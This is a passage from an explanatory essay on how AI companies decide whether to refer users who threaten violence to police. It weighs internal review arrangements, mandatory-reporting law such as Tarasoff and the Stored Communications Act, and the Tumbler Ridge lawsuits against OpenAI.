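It can be hard to judge a referral even afterwards, as shown by a case that OpenAI itself linked to as a useful example. Rijo describes the arrest of a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer who, the authorities alleged, had spent two months talking to ChatGPT about killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. OpenAI informed the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody before his release on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues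 that OpenAI handed over only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies.

The referral may have saved a child's life or led to the detention of a man who would have hurt nobody. If the lawyer is right about the missing replies, the authorities lacked context, like a reviewer who sees only the flagged sentence. A threat typed in response to a chatbot's story suggestion means something different from one the user volunteered. A company should therefore send both sides of the conversation, along with the best evidence that the user is harmless. Counting back 54 days puts the arrest in June, so the referral came before the quarter covered by OpenAI's figure of 200.

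Over-reporting can harm potential victims too. If every AI company sent the police each doubtful case, officers could develop the same alert fatigue as hospital doctors and overlook real threats.

These objections support a high standard for referral and careful preparation of each case. A second reader can apply the same standard, so the objections do not support letting one manager's refusal stand without a second look. The Tumbler Ridge case does not refute the objections, because nobody can know whether the police would have prevented the attack. That depends on what they would have found in June 2025 and what the law would have let them do about it.

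### Three ways past a refusal

The example with 1,080 cases can also be used to compare arrangements inside a company. Suppose investigators recommend referring 60 of the 80 dangerous users and 100 of the 1,000 others. A manager then approves half of the correct recommendations and 30% of the mistaken ones.

| Arrangement | Dangerous users referred | Other users referred |
|---|---|---|
| The manager has the final say | 30 | 30 |
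| A second person reconsiders each refusal | 45 | 51 |
| Investigators may refer on their own authority | 60 | 100 |

The second row assumes that the second person is as accurate as the manager and does not defer to the first decision. Compared with the manager alone, a second opinion produces 1.4 extra mistaken referrals for each extra dangerous user referred, and giving investigators their own right to refer produces 2.3. The second opinion also adds little work, because the manager refuses only 100 recommendations in three months, or about one a day. A company without enough staff to read its whole queue twice can still review these refusals.

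None of the arrangements in the table identifies the 20 dangerous users whom the investigators never recommended. To look for them, a company would have to audit dismissed flags.

Child protection law offers a precedent for giving individual employees the right to refer a case. California requires teachers, doctors and many other professionals to report suspected child abuse themselves, and forbids supervisors from impeding a report or punishing them for making one. A safety investigator with the same right would not need to persuade an executive worried about publicity. But unlike a teacher, who usually knows the child, an investigator has only the conversation to go on. An angry or prejudiced employee could also misuse the right. A company could require two investigators to agree on each referral and notify the legal department, and guarantee that neither is penalized for a referral made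 in good faith.

The second opinion would have to come from someone who does not report to the person who refused. A colleague who knows that the chief strategy officer has said no is unlikely to be as independent as assumed in the calculation. The second reader should see the case without the first decision and should have the power to send it to the police, because the manager could overrule someone who can only advise.

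An outside body would be more independent. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people examining the safety systems are those who make money from them. A panel of threat-assessment specialists, funded by several companies, could remove that conflict of interest and might notice a user who had moved from one chatbot to another. The panel would have to answer within hours, day and night. It would also need the authority that Ofqual's advisory group lacked when the British regulator used an algorithm to adjust exam grades. Companies would have to share private conversations with another organisation.

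To avoid the urgent deadline, the panel could instead examine a sample of refusals every few months, with the names removed, and publish how often it disagreed. This would come too late for the cases in the sample, but it would show the company whether its threshold was too high. Managers would probably also explain their refusals better if they knew that specialists might read them.

### Whether the law should require a report

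Each of those arrangements depends on the company's willingness to adopt it. A legal duty would apply regardless, and experience with child sexual abuse material suggests that such a duty can influence what a company looks for. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* recounts that OpenAI's investigators were at one time searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and, as the law required, child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of self-harm or distress in conversations.

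Child-safety reporting is a poor guide to how a duty to report threats would work. OpenAI made about 700 child-safety reports a day in the first half of 2026. An abusive image is itself evidence of a crime, whereas reporting a threat requires predicting whether a conversation will lead to violence. If the law punished companies for missed threats but not for mistaken reports, they would have the same incentives as the reviewer in the payoff table and would report almost everything.

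The wording of a duty to report therefore matters. The duty could apply only after a trained person had judged a threat credible, so that companies could not comply by forwarding raw flags. It could also protect companies that report in good faith, and punish failures of process, such as having no investigator on shift, rather than honest errors of judgement. The duty in Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act is simpler, since a suspicion is enough to trigger it and the danger need not be imminent.

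American courts may create a duty to warn before any legislature does. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI asked the federal courts on 7 December 2026 to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge cases, arguing that it has no "special duty to warn as a psychotherapist" does when a patient seriously threatens a readily identifiable person.

The psychotherapist's duty comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, decided by the California Supreme Court in 1976. A student had told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who briefly detained the student and let him go. The psychologist's superior then ordered no further action to detain him. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and the student killed her. The court held that a therapist whose patient presents a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect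 that person.

The case resembles what the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs allege, because in that case too someone who had heard the threat raised the alarm and a superior stopped the matter. OpenAI can reply that a therapist examines a patient, has professional training in assessing danger and sees perhaps a few dozen people a week. Even if a court accepts the comparison, it may not help the plaintiffs much, because a rule about readily identifiable victims fits a threat against one former supervisor better than a threat against a school when the user names nobody.

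Another American law, the Stored Communications Act, may help explain why companies rely on imminence. It restricts what certain providers may disclose about their users' messages, but lets them tell the authorities if they believe in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. A company that expects to be covered has a reason to wait for something that looks like an emergency. It is unclear whether the Act covers chatbots. In a ruling of 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT.

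The courts have not yet decided whether OpenAI did anything wrong. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, attributed the September lawsuits to the company's decision to walk away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). OpenAI responded with dozens of motions arguing that the cases belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). The province itself had sued the company by 22 September for failing to notify the authorities (Moon, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

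American officials are also putting pressure on AI companies. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and is conducting a separate criminal investigation into the company over a shooting at Florida State University. ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) reports that a coalition of state and local prosecutors has urged AI companies to do more to prevent people from using their services to plan gun violence.

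Corley's ruling will make some of the evidence public. *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports the order, and Bot Mutiny describes it in more detail. Corley refused to seal the conversations wholesale and allowed redactions only for instructions on making weapons and for references to third parties. She told the plaintiffs to file their amended complaints publicly on 8 December, but has not yet decided what happens to the complete logs. The conversations may show what OpenAI's reviewers could have known in June 2025. The plaintiffs will need the company's internal records to establish who recommended a referral and who refused it.
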